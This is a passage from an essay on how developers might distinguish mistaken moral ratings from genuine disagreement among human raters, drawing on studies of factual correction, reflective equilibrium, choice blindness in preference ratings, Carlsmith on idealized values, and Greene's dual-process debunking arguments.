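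Doris and Plakias also draw on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who sent American employers letters from an invented job applicant. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. Southern employers responded more sympathetically than northern ones. When the applicant's crime was stealing a car, region made no difference. It's hard to think of a fact about the fight that the northerners knew and the southerners didn't. Critics reply that both groups may have thought the killing was wrong, and that the southerners may have been more willing to forgive it.

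No one knows how much disagreement would remain among fully informed people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls confident estimates premature, partly because philosophers have not agreed on which influences on a judgment count as shortcomings. Developers can use the screen without an estimate because it checks one rating at a time, but they should expect many disagreements to remain afterward.

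### Whether correcting beliefs changes moral judgments

Researchers have tested Marshall's prediction about the death penalty. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that a 1976 study confirmed it. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, describe the support from earlier studies as mixed.

Watamura, Ioku and Mukai (2023), in *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty*, ran four experiments in Japan on supporters of capital punishment. Two weeks earlier, they had asked the participants why they supported it. In each experiment, some participants read information that might count against the death penalty and others did not. The effects below are standardised. Zero means no effect, and a minus sign means that support rose.

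| Information | Effect on opposition to the death penalty |
|---|---|
| Essay arguing that executions do not deter crime | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Story of a man who spent nine years in custody after a false arrest | 0.24 |
| "4.1% of murder convictions are false" | 0.19 |
| The same 4.1% figure, in a new experiment | −0.13 |
| A rate of 1%, in that same new experiment | −0.22 |

Strangely, giving participants a false-conviction rate raised support for the death penalty among those who favored it for reasons other than retribution. In the researchers' model, support was 60% without any figure, 71% with a rate of 1% and 75% with a rate of 4.1%. If the figures had reassured participants who expected a higher rate, the lower one should have raised support more. Watamura and colleagues suspect a boomerang effect, in which people who feel pressure to change their minds move the other way. They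 did not measure how high participants thought the rates were, so we can't tell whether the information changed those beliefs.

The story of the false arrest lowered support more than any statistic did, even though anyone who already knew that courts convict innocent people learned little from it. Perhaps it made the risk easier to grasp, or aroused sympathy. A developer who wants only to correct beliefs should be wary of evidence in this form.

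More information may have a steadier effect. *Does depth of information matter?* (2024) compared three groups, totaling 168 students, who took a full course on the death penalty, heard a one-week lecture on it within another course, or studied sociology without covering it. The full course was more likely to increase both knowledge and opposition to the death penalty. But students who take such a course may differ from those who don't, and a semester-long course is impractical for checking a rating.

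Newer experiments start with the belief behind the attitude, as the screen does. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), a language model asked people about an issue they felt strongly about and identified the factual belief they described as central to their view. It then wrote a counterargument to that belief, a counterargument to a relevant belief they had not mentioned, or an unrelated text. Both counterarguments weakened the beliefs they addressed for at least a week, but arguing against the central belief changed the attitude more, and for longer. Earlier fact-checking studies found that corrections changed beliefs but barely affected attitudes, perhaps because the corrected beliefs often mattered little to those attitudes.

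Choosing the right belief to correct may matter more than personalising the message. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI-written messages changed political attitudes, but messages tailored to a person's traits and beliefs were little more persuasive than a single generic one. In ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a study of 1,224 adults, conversations with an AI system weakened belief in the conspiracy theories and improved views of Jews among participants who had started with an unfavourable view. Most of these studies measured attitudes to policies or groups rather than verdicts on particular acts, so they offer only indirect evidence about moral ratings.

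### Values disguised as facts

People may adopt factual beliefs because they suit their values. Someone who thinks murderers deserve to die has a motive to believe that executions deter murder, and will keep the moral view even if the deterrence claim is disproved. Watamura and colleagues note that participants who cited deterrence may actually have wanted retribution. In such cases the factual belief is still false, but the rating wasn't based on it.

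People do accept some unwelcome facts, however. Velez and Liu, in *Confronting Core Issues*, observe that recent studies on heated political issues rarely find people growing more confident in their views when they meet opposing arguments. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports the effect described in its title on a highly partisan subject, and cites recent work in which people's beliefs usually move towards the evidence.

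A rater may also give up one factual reason and produce another. Suppose Paul accepts the burglary figures but then objects that the answer would tempt teenagers, and when the developer answers that, Paul worries about locksmiths' incomes. He may have had three reasons from the start, each enough by itself. Or he may have disliked the request first and looked for reasons afterwards. Something similar happened in the experiments on "moral dumbfounding" that Fitzpatrick mentions, where people condemned consensual incest between siblings without being able to explain why.

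The developer could ask Paul beforehand whether he would change his rating if burglaries turned out to be rare. Researchers have asked supporters of the death penalty similar questions, but Watamura and colleagues point out that someone who has just named deterrence as their reason feels pressure to answer yes. Whatever Paul says, the questioning has to end somewhere. If he keeps his rating after the developer has corrected every factual reason he offered for it, he may be stubborn, but the screen has not shown that the rating is mistaken.

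Some words that raters use mix description with evaluation, which makes it hard to separate factual disagreements from moral ones. The encyclopedia's entry on moral psychology gives "insult" as an example, and "harm" often works the same way. Two raters might agree that a joke about a colleague's stammer would make him blush and that he would forget it by evening, but disagree about whether this counts as harm. If a developer asked them only "How harmful is this?", their different scores could easily be mistaken for a factual dispute. Asking separately about embarrassment, its duration and its likelihood would show that they agree on what would happen.

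Developers also cannot always establish the facts. If experts put the chance of a burglary somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, the expected loss is between $2 and $10. Nadia and Paul's limit of $5 falls inside that range, so developers cannot tell from the evidence which of their ratings is mistaken, though they can tell that Paul's estimate of 1 in 100 was too high. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for how AI systems should treat changing preferences, says that a system should at least not increase the factual errors behind people's preferences. It excludes moral disagreement from this rule and cautions that judgments about factual error can be uncertain.

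Raters may also distrust the evidence for decent reasons. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) used charts to correct Americans' beliefs about their political opponents, but the effects were small. Some participants doubted that the data applied to the real world and pointed to recent events that seemed to contradict it. A person who trusts this month's news over an older survey may be wrong without being irrational. If such a rater keeps the belief and the rating, the developer can record that the two go together and that the evidence is against the belief. If the developer counted the refusal to change them as an error in itself, the screen would be testing whether raters defer.

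### When the majority has the facts wrong

So far the rater suspected of error has been the one who disagrees with the rest, but most of the raters can also share a false belief. Suppose a British user asks a chatbot for a birthday joke about a clumsy friend, and the draft calls the friend "spastic". Eight American raters find it harmless because they know the word only as a synonym for clumsy. Two British raters mark it as harmful because in Britain it is a slur against disabled people. All ten think a chatbot shouldn't put slurs in birthday jokes.

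A majority vote would keep the joke and record the two British ratings as errors. If the developer asks all ten raters what the word means to a British reader and then shows them a British dictionary, most of the other eight will probably change their answers. If seven do, the vote goes from 8–2 in favour of the joke to 9–1 against it. Adding more American raters at the start would only have widened the majority, since they would all have misread the same word.

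Knowing a dialect can also make a rater more lenient, because raters who don't speak it may hear a threat in what its speakers recognise as a friendly greeting. In both cases the developer should ask what each rater takes the words to mean rather than infer this from where the rater lives. Two British raters who both know that the word is a slur can still disagree about whether a novelist may have a cruel character say it.

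A developer who screens only the dissenters will never find such cases. The majority could also be mistaken in the kidney case. Most raters chose A because A is younger and they assumed A would gain more years. Suppose that A's notes mention a heart drug, and that the lone rater for B is a nurse who knows that doctors prescribe it only to patients with a short time to live. By the majority's own rule of favoring the patient who would gain more years, the kidney should go to B.

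## What the rater would take back on reflection

The rater who chose Patient B in ten seconds had no false belief that a doctor could correct, but would have chosen Patient A after an hour of unhurried thought. Some philosophers would call the first rating a mistake simply because the rater would not endorse it on reflection.

The main attraction of this view is that only raters themselves can overrule their judgments. If a developer changes a rater's answer from B to A because most people chose A, the rater can fairly complain that the developer has replaced their opinion with other people's. The rater has no such complaint if they switch to A themselves after deciding they answered too quickly. People often treat their own judgments this way. For example, someone might leave an angry email in the drafts folder overnight and delete it in the morning without feeling silenced.

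Reflection can also reveal mistakes that the tests for contradiction and false belief miss. Ruth gave two incompatible answers about how to divide surgical days, and only she can decide which to keep. Other people are consistent and well informed but would still change their minds on reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity can be expected to save several lives but is inclined to spend the money on a grand piano. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would want to give the money away.

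### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

The best-known account of moral reflection comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed a decision procedure for ethics in 1951. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) explain in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that Rawls started from considered judgments rather than gut reactions. Considered judgments are those of people who are impartial, know the relevant facts, have a sympathetic understanding of the human interests at stake, and try hard to overcome prejudice.

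Such a person then looks for principles that fit these judgments. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, the person revises one or the other, and carries on until everything fits together. This end state is called reflective equilibrium. In the "wide" version, the person's background theories, such as a theory of what people are like, have to fit as well.

Lena, an invented rater, chose B in ten seconds. When an interviewer asks her for a principle, she says that the patient who has waited longest should get the kidney. The interviewer describes a patient who has waited eight years but would live only a month with the kidney, and another who has waited seven years and would live for thirty more. Lena would choose the second patient, which contradicts her principle, so she narrows it to apply only between patients who would gain about the same number of years. A would gain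 more years than B, so she takes back her rating for B.

Viktor begins with the same rating and principle as Lena and reacts to the two new patients in the same way. But he decides that waiting time should settle the matter unless the transplant would be almost useless. B would gain far more than a month, so Viktor keeps his rating. Savulescu and colleagues think that people with different starting points are unlikely to reach a consensus by this method, and Lena and Viktor reach different conclusions even from the same starting point. This is quite a good result for a developer who wants to tell error from disagreement, because it shows that Lena's rating was mistaken by her own standards and Viktor's was not, although the two ratings were identical in the dataset.

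Reflection may only make bad judgments more consistent. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks many of our judgments about particular cases come from old religions and outdated customs, and that we would do best to forget them. Thomas Scanlon, by contrast, calls reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method" because he thinks the apparent alternatives are illusory. Anyone who argues for rejecting a judgment has to appeal to another judgment they trust more, which is already a step in the method.

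### Ideal observers and fully informed selves

Other philosophers ask what someone would conclude under conditions that nobody has ever met. Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that calling an act right is a claim about how an ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no personal stake, and is calm and consistent. Firth's account sets one standard for everybody, but it loses much of the appeal of reflection, because a rater who learns that an ideal observer would choose A can reply that the observer is somebody else.

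Full-information accounts base the standard on what the individual would want if better informed. Henry Sidgwick suggested that a person's good is what they would desire if they accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the results of every course open to them. Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. Both were mainly concerned with what is good for a person or rational for them to want, but the same test works for moral ratings. On this approach, a rating for B is mistaken if the rater would reject it with all the relevant information vividly in mind.

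Developers cannot interview a fully informed version of a rater, so they can either give the actual rater time, arguments and a second chance to answer, or predict what the rater would conclude. If the rater takes an answer back, the developer has heard it directly from the rater, whereas a prediction that the rater would do so has the same authority only if it is right.

### Reflection on the public's behalf

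Savulescu and colleagues have adapted reflective equilibrium to make policy from millions of people's judgments. Their example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected over 40 million data points on whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone.

They would first screen the data, a step they call "laundering". Researchers would check that judgments don't depend on wording, order or passing moods, that participants understood the question and had time to reflect, and that the sample represents the population. Policymakers and other deliberators would then compare the surviving judgments with several moral theories and with widely accepted principles. A judgment gains weight with each theory that supports it. Participants preferred to spare more lives over fewer, which both utilitarians and contractualists would support. They also preferred to spare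 women over men, which utilitarians, contractualists and Kantians would all reject, at least if sex makes no reliable difference to well-being, so that preference would be dropped however many people shared it.

This may be a sensible way to write rules for cars. According to a job notice (Bauer, 2026), a national research programme in Singapore is named after the method and includes AI among its subjects. But the method doesn't show that the people who would spare women made a mistake by their own standards, since they never took back their judgments. Officials and experts reflected for them, partly using theories the participants may not hold. Savulescu and colleagues are open about this. They want legitimate and justified policies, and they think even the most considered and widely shared judgments can be wrong.

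They also suggest correcting what people say in surveys by what people do, which may even work against reflection. In earlier research by the Moral Machine group, 76% of participants said they would prefer cars to save the most lives. Yet they rated their willingness to buy a car that protected them and their families at 50 out of 100, and a car that would sacrifice them at 19. A participant who thought about this mismatch might well decide that their survey answer was right and their buying preference was selfish.

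### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

Computational linguists have built a working version of the individual test. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate annotators' errors from differences of opinion that they can justify, though in textual inference rather than morality. Annotators read a passage and a second sentence, then decided whether the passage makes the sentence true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

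Four annotators labelled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label but had to explain each label in one sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether all the explanations, with the names removed, made sense for their labels. These included the annotator's own explanations, which they may or may not have recognised.

In one item, the passage said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second sentence said they can cost as much as $5. In the first round, one annotator chose contradiction because the passage mentioned cents and not $5, while two others pointed out that the passage gives no upper limit. In the second round, two of the other annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction, but the annotator who wrote it did not. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted the contradiction label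 as an error because they relied on that annotator's verdict rather than the others'.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label on an item as an error if none of the annotators who gave it endorsed their own explanation for it. Annotators endorsed 1,712 of their explanations, or 88.57%. The items had 878 distinct labels before the second round and 749 afterwards, so 129 labels, about 15%, were errors. The researchers report that self-identified errors affected 188 of the 500 items. This is more than the 129 wrong labels, presumably because a label is kept if even one of the annotators who gave it endorsed their explanation. Plenty of disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 labels per item, down from about 1.8.

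A developer could run the same two rounds on the kidney question. The rater who misread the screen would probably be baffled to see an argument for A filed under B and would reject it, while the rater who thinks waiting creates a claim would accept the argument as a good one. The method would need some changes, though. A person may write a clumsy explanation for a judgment they firmly hold, so the developer should ask separately whether the rater still accepts the rating. The annotators also saw one another's reasons in the second round, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague had a better argument. That is usually welcome in textual inference, because everyone can check the passage. With a moral question, it is harder to tell whether a rater has seen a mistake or deferred to a confident writer.

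### Predicting what people would take back

Waiting a month and paying everyone twice is slow and expensive, so a developer may prefer the kind of AI prediction that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose. The data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues are a rare chance to check such predictions, because the annotators went back to their answers.

The researchers had several methods rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. GPT-4, which was given the explanations, did best among the AI systems. Of the 100 labels it ranked most suspicious, the annotators had disowned 46. A random selection would have contained about 15, so GPT-4 clearly did better than chance. But a developer who deleted all 100 would have removed 54 labels that at least one annotator who gave them still defended, and would have missed almost two thirds of the errors. Newer models may well do better.

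A label's popularity was a worse guide to whether it was a mistake. For each label, the researchers knew how many of 100 crowd workers had chosen it in an earlier project. On a second look, the annotators rejected only 35 of the 100 least popular labels. So somebody still thought most of these labels were right, even though a majority vote would treat them as the most likely mistakes.

A developer who wants to predict how raters would revise their moral judgments on reflection should at least have some raters reflect, as these researchers did, and compare the predictions with their answers. Otherwise nobody will know whether the predictions match the raters' considered views or only express the system's own judgments.

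### Whether reflection uncovers a view or creates one

The rater who hastily chose B may have come to favour A during the hour of reflection, rather than discovering that they had favoured it all along. Someone who comes to love olives at forty was not mistaken to dislike them at ten. If reflection creates moral views, a changed answer may show only that the rater has changed.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reports an experiment that illustrates this worry. The experimenters asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news. The experimenters then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a glued slip of paper had reversed the meaning of two of the statements. For example, a person who had agreed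 that the government should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should.

Participants noticed or later claimed to have suspected about 47% of the reversals. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but participants still missed almost a third of the reversals on statements they had rated 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. Failing to notice such reversals is called choice blindness.

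Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the attitudes people failed to defend were never real, since that would mean half the Swedish population had no views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also suggest that participants may have been healthily open-minded about complicated questions. A more mundane possibility is that participants set aside a real opinion because the form seemed to contradict it, as people normally trust that a form they filled in a minute ago still has the same words on it. Whichever explanation is right, a fluent defence of a rating is poor evidence that the rater held that view beforehand.

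Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried something similar with the kind of ratings used in RLHF. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. They did not notice 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

That number does not mean that 91% of ratings are worthless, because the workers had already made their choices before the swap, most of the material was not about morality, and the page did not show the two responses side by side. Wu also used AI models, with manual checks, to sort the justifications by content. In 21% of the swapped trials, the worker gave reasons that fitted the substituted response, as someone inventing a preference would. In 34.5%, the reasons fitted the response the worker had originally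 chosen, even though the worker had not reported anything odd. In 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to classify. Wu concludes that the way developers ask for preferences helps create them. But the workers who described their original choice seem to have kept some trace of a preference they already had.

Suppose a rater meant to choose A but clicked B, and the next page reads "You chose B. Why?" Wu's results suggest that the rater may well explain why B is better. The question could even change the rater's mind. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in choice blindness experiments have shown a stronger preference for the substituted option immediately afterwards. Developers who want to catch slips would be safer asking the original question again, without showing the earlier answer, and comparing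 the two answers.

### How much does thinking harder help?

People who think about ethics for a living may have settled views that a short reflection could bring out. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group were told to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first reaction and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer.

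Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar threatens five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Participants gave the two acts the same rating 24% of the time when they read Switch first and 45% of the time when they read Push first. Wording mattered even more. On versions of the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths, and 32% did when the options described lives saved.

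The instructions to reflect did not shrink either effect. Neither did expertise, or philosophers' reports that they already had a stable opinion about the cases. But the instructions did change people's judgments. Across Push and a similar case in which a trapdoor drops the victim, 54% of the participants without instructions rated the act and the switch alike, compared with 39% of those told to reflect. A developer who saw only that ratings had changed after reflection might wrongly conclude that they had improved, when they depended no less on the order of the questions.

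The principles that people use in reflective equilibrium may be unstable too. In their earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers saw the cases affected whether they later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. With one order, 62% endorsed it, and with the other, 46% did. The later study did not replicate this difference (59% and 62%), so the evidence is mixed.

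Reflection may still be useful. The participants with instructions typically spent about a minute and a half on their first boxcar case, which is twice as long as the other participants but still not long. Some order effects may also be reasonable. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) cites evidence that people treat the first case as new information and update their beliefs before judging the second. Reflection may also work better when people have something specific to reconsider. The participants in *Fallible but improvable* resolved almost half of their inconsistencies when they could look at the pairs again, whereas Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave general advice about considering other descriptions.

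In the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues heard people reflect aloud. While explaining their views, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether some feature of a patient was relevant. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter. But when faced with two particular patients, the participant began to use it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Keswani and colleagues describe this as constructing preferences.

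The participant could equally have cared about quality of life from the start and only noticed during the conversation that working hours were related to it. An observer can't tell from one conversation whether it revealed the concern or created it. If the participant already had the concern, it should turn up again next month with a different interviewer and different patients, but if the conversation created it, another conversation might create a different concern.

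### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith asks what would happen if different ways of reflecting led the same person to different conclusions. He questions a theory he calls idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable relative to a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. He had treated the theory as roughly his best guess about ethics, but he argues that there are many ways to idealize someone and the theory needs to pick one.

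Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Enoch's point that the ideal judge of the time is whoever gets the time right. The time doesn't depend on the judge, so we can find out which conditions make for accurate judgments. A moral realist can treat reflection the same way, as an instrument that may or may not detect moral truths. But if a person's reflective conclusions are what make something valuable for them, we have nothing further to check those conclusions against.

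The order in which people learn things can affect the views they end up with, even if they eventually learn all the same things, so full information may not settle what a rater would take back. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who knows that reading a certain novel would turn them into an egoist. The novel contains no false claims and no bad logic. The altruist regards it as brainwashing, but after reading it would regard it as a revelation. What this person values depends on whether their idealized version should have read the novel, and more information doesn't resolve that question.

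One could let people choose their own procedure for reflecting. But many people have never thought about how they would like to reflect, and those who have may be torn between several methods. They can also choose badly, for instance by picking a method that shields their present beliefs from awkward facts. Carlsmith then considers asking which procedure they would choose if they were already idealized. This test is circular, and it is also too easy to pass, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips may be very grateful for the brainwashing.

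The kidney question shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. One rater who chose B might spend an hour reading about how long transplant patients survive, while another spends an hour on a dialysis ward with people who have waited for years. Both are learning relevant facts. If the reading would lead a rater to A and the visit would lead the same rater to B, there is no single answer to what that rater would say on reflection, and a developer who offers only the reading has partly chosen the result.

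Even if all procedures agreed, some raters would keep views that most people find appalling. Carlsmith concedes that an idealized agent could coherently want to maximise suffering. Similarly, a rater who sincerely favours patients from home may still do so after any amount of thought, in which case reflection gives no grounds for calling the rating a mistake.

### Requiring agreement, or calling the rating unsettled

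Carlsmith discusses the hope that different procedures will converge. A developer could turn this hope into a requirement, and call a rating mistaken only if the rater would withdraw it under several quite different kinds of reflection. Suppose three more raters all chose B at first:

| Rater | After reading arguments alone | After discussion with other raters | After talking to patients | Status of the rating for B |
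|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | A | A | A | Mistaken by his own standards |
| Priya | A | B | A | Unsettled |
| Samuel | B | B | B | Endorsed |

Jonas's change of mind doesn't seem to depend on how he reflected, so there is good reason to think his first answer misrepresented his view. Priya's change of mind does depend on how she reflected, and a developer who had offered her only the reading would have put her in the same category as Jonas.

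The requirement also gives some protection against noise. Suppose a rater's answer has a 20% chance of changing at random each time, which is the top of the range in the survey of repeated kidney questions. If the changes are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The requirement works less well for raters who have no view. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will choose A three times in a row with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so out of 100 such raters who had chosen B, the developer would wrongly put 12 or 13 in the same row as Jonas. Asking the question twice under each procedure would reduce that number.

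A harder problem is that a rater who has gone through one procedure doesn't come fresh to the next. Jonas brings what he read to the discussion, and both to the hospital. The developer could vary the order or assign different raters to different procedures, but the second design would show how groups respond, not what any one rater would have done. The procedures may also agree because of something they share. If the same company wrote the reading, chose the discussion leaders and picked the patients, Jonas may have been exposed to the same bias three times.

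The other reply is to make a weaker claim. Carlsmith points out that many useful concepts have vague boundaries. Some people are bald, for example, even though no exact number of hairs marks the boundary. He also expects a person's possible idealized selves to agree on a lot, even if they disagree on the rest. In Priya's case, the developer can record that her answer changes with how she thinks about the question, without accusing her of anything. This is true whether reflection uncovers her views or creates them.

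The developer still has to decide how much Priya's rating should count. If the developer discards all unsettled ratings, labelling hers "unsettled" has made no difference to her. Keeping both her answers, with a note of what led to each, would preserve more of what she thinks. The developer should also put some of the majority through the same exercise, since many of those who chose A may have spent only ten seconds on it too.

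## Discounting judgments by the psychological process behind them

In the kidney example, one rater chose Patient B because B came from the rater's own home town, without noticing that this was the reason. Reflection may not correct this, because after an hour of thought the rater might have an excellent argument about waiting time and feel surer of B than before. If we knew where the judgment came from, we might still trust it less.

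In philosophy, a debunking argument is an argument that a judgment deserves less trust because of what caused it. The best-known examples in ethics come from the philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene, who criticize the whole class of judgments that appeal to people's rights and duties. If they are right, a developer could discount a rating based on such a judgment even when the rater is consistent, knows the facts and stands by the rating after careful thought.

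### Two trolley cases and two kinds of thinking

Greene's research began with a puzzle about runaway trolleys, similar to the boxcar cases that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave to philosophers. In the switch case, someone hits a switch that turns a trolley away from five workmen and towards one. In the footbridge case, someone saves the five by pushing a very large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger, although both acts kill one person and save five.

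Philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that would justify treating the two cases differently. The doctrine of double effect is one candidate, since the plan uses the stranger to stop the trolley, whereas the lone workman's death is only a side effect. But Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, notes that for nearly every principle, someone has devised a trolley case where it seems to give the wrong answer. Instead of looking for a principle, Greene studied what happens in people's minds when they judge these cases.

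Joshua Greene's dual-process theory holds that moral judgments come from two kinds of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. The thought of pushing a man to his death sets off an automatic emotional response, while the thought of hitting a switch sets off a weaker one or none, which leaves people free to compare five deaths with one.

Greene links the two kinds of thinking to two families of moral theory. Consequentialist theories, such as utilitarianism, judge acts only by their results. Deontological theories hold that rights and duties limit what we may do for the sake of good results. According to Greene, approval of the switch is a characteristically consequentialist judgment and comes mainly from conscious reasoning, while refusal to push is characteristically deontological and comes mainly from automatic emotion. This reverses the usual view, which links deontology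 to reason and consequentialism to emotion.

The early evidence came from brain scans that Greene and his colleagues took while people considered about 60 dilemmas, a third of them "personal" ones like the footbridge case. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones like the switch case produced more in areas associated with reasoning and working memory. Other laboratories found that patients with damage to an emotion-related part of the brain were more willing than other people to sacrifice one person to save several. *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (Greene 2010) adds an experiment in which people first solved maths problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Their moral judgments afterwards were more consequentialist, as one would expect if they had learned from the problems to distrust their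 first reaction.

None of this shows the alarm is mistaken, so Singer and Greene need a further argument. They have two, which are easy to confuse.

### Influences that should not count

Singer argues that we evolved strong emotional reactions to close-range violence, such as hitting, pushing or strangling, because for most of our history people could hurt each other only in those ways. We have no such reaction to killing someone by throwing a switch. But Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether someone kills "in a way that was possible a million years ago" or by a newer method, and concludes that nothing justifies our different responses.

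Greene and his colleagues tested which feature of the footbridge case people respond to. They gave each of four groups a different version of the case, varying how the stranger falls onto the track.

| What the agent does | Participants who approve |
|---|---|
| Pushes the stranger by hand | 31% |
| Pushes the stranger with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside the stranger | 59% |
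| Opens the trapdoor with a switch somewhere else | 63% |

Touch and distance made little difference to approval. Approval nearly doubled when the agent did not use what Greene calls personal force, meaning roughly that the agent's own muscles move the victim. Participants may have doubted that pushing would save the five, so the researchers asked what they expected to happen. Adjusting for their answers shrank the gap between the standard switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%.

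The argument from morally irrelevant factors then has three steps:

1. Personal force strongly influences people's judgments about trolley cases.
2. Personal force makes no difference to whether these acts are acceptable.
3. So people's judgments about these cases are at least somewhat unreliable.

Greene compares this with jury studies that found a defendant's race affects verdicts in capital cases. Concluding that some of those verdicts are unfair also requires the moral premise that race ought not to matter, which almost everybody accepts. Step 2 has similar support. Berker, who rejects Greene's conclusion, writes that no reasonable philosopher would say it matters morally whether someone does harm with bare hands or from a distance.

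This is a good argument for a narrow conclusion. When the agent pushed the stranger by hand, 69% of participants disapproved. When the agent stood beside the stranger and used a switch to open a trapdoor, without personal force, 41% still disapproved. Assuming the trapdoor makes nobody stricter, about three in five of those who object to pushing would also object to the trapdoor. Personal force does not explain these participants' objection, so the argument gives a developer no reason to discount it.

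The experiment also doesn't show which version people judge badly. Perhaps pushing the man provokes a stronger emotional reaction than the act deserves. Or perhaps killing a man always deserves that reaction, and using a switch weakens it. Someone who drops bombs from a great height may feel less than someone who kills with a knife, but we would not normally treat the bomber's calm as a better guide to whether killing is wrong.

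Greene thinks the alarm must be at fault. A person who counts only deaths gets the same result in all four versions, so counting cannot be what makes people treat them differently. That is correct, but ignoring one irrelevant factor is an easy standard to meet. People who approve of every killing and people who forbid every killing also ignore personal force.

Greene concedes that people also respond to the difference between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect, which many philosophers consider important. He still expects science eventually to show that every influence pulling us away from consequentialism is one we would all call irrelevant. He calls this a "grand ambition", which seems accurate.

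### Automatic reactions to new problems

The other argument does not require identifying an irrelevant factor. Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well for portraits and landscapes because the manufacturer knew customers would take them. A photographer should use the manual mode for a kind of picture nobody has tried before.

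Greene thinks our automatic moral reactions also depend on trial and error, whether in our own lives, our culture or the evolution of our species. He illustrates this with Nick and Danielle, a half-brother and half-sister who met as adults and fell in love. Suppose both have had operations that make pregnancy very unlikely. If our revulsion at incest evolved to prevent genetic disease, it is responding to a danger that is almost absent here. Greene says that if the relationship does no harm, and if nobody can justify condemning it without appealing to intuition, we have no reason to believe it is wrong, though he does not infer that it must be acceptable.

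His favourite example, and Singer's, is poverty. Most people feel they must rescue a child drowning in front of them but feel little obligation to save a distant child with a donation. Our ancestors could not save a stranger on another continent at little cost, so our feelings could not have adapted to that possibility.

*Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014) uses dual-process theory to argue that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* (Lott, 2016) describes the argument's central principle, which is that we should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning when a moral problem is unfamiliar, because it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our instincts handled it well. Greene thinks this holds whatever we mean by handling a problem well, so people with different moral theories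 could accept it.

This would let developers discount far more judgments than the argument about personal force would. For example, whether a chatbot should imitate a user's dead mother is a new question, so a developer might discount every quick, uneasy "no" without saying what the raters had got wrong. The developer could also discount raters who still said "no" after reflection, because Greene holds that deontological reasoning mostly serves to justify conclusions that people have already reached by intuition.

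Greene once compared deontologists to Alice, who says she likes men for their wit and kindness but turns out to like every date over six foot four and none below it. Lott points out that the comparison no longer fits once Greene admits that people do respond to the difference between means and side effects. Alice is wrong about what attracts her, whereas a deontologist who cites that difference is at least partly right about what moves their judgment.

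The principle about unfamiliar problems is reasonable, but it is hard to say which problems it covers. According to Lott, Greene offers two signs that a problem is unfamiliar: it arises from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about what to do without seeming to disagree about the nonmoral facts. By the second sign, almost every disagreement that survives a check of the facts would be evidence that somebody's intuitions have failed. That can't be right in general, because people have argued for thousands of years about when to show mercy to a thief, and that problem is familiar. Even if we accept the second sign, it casts doubt on the intuitions of both sides.

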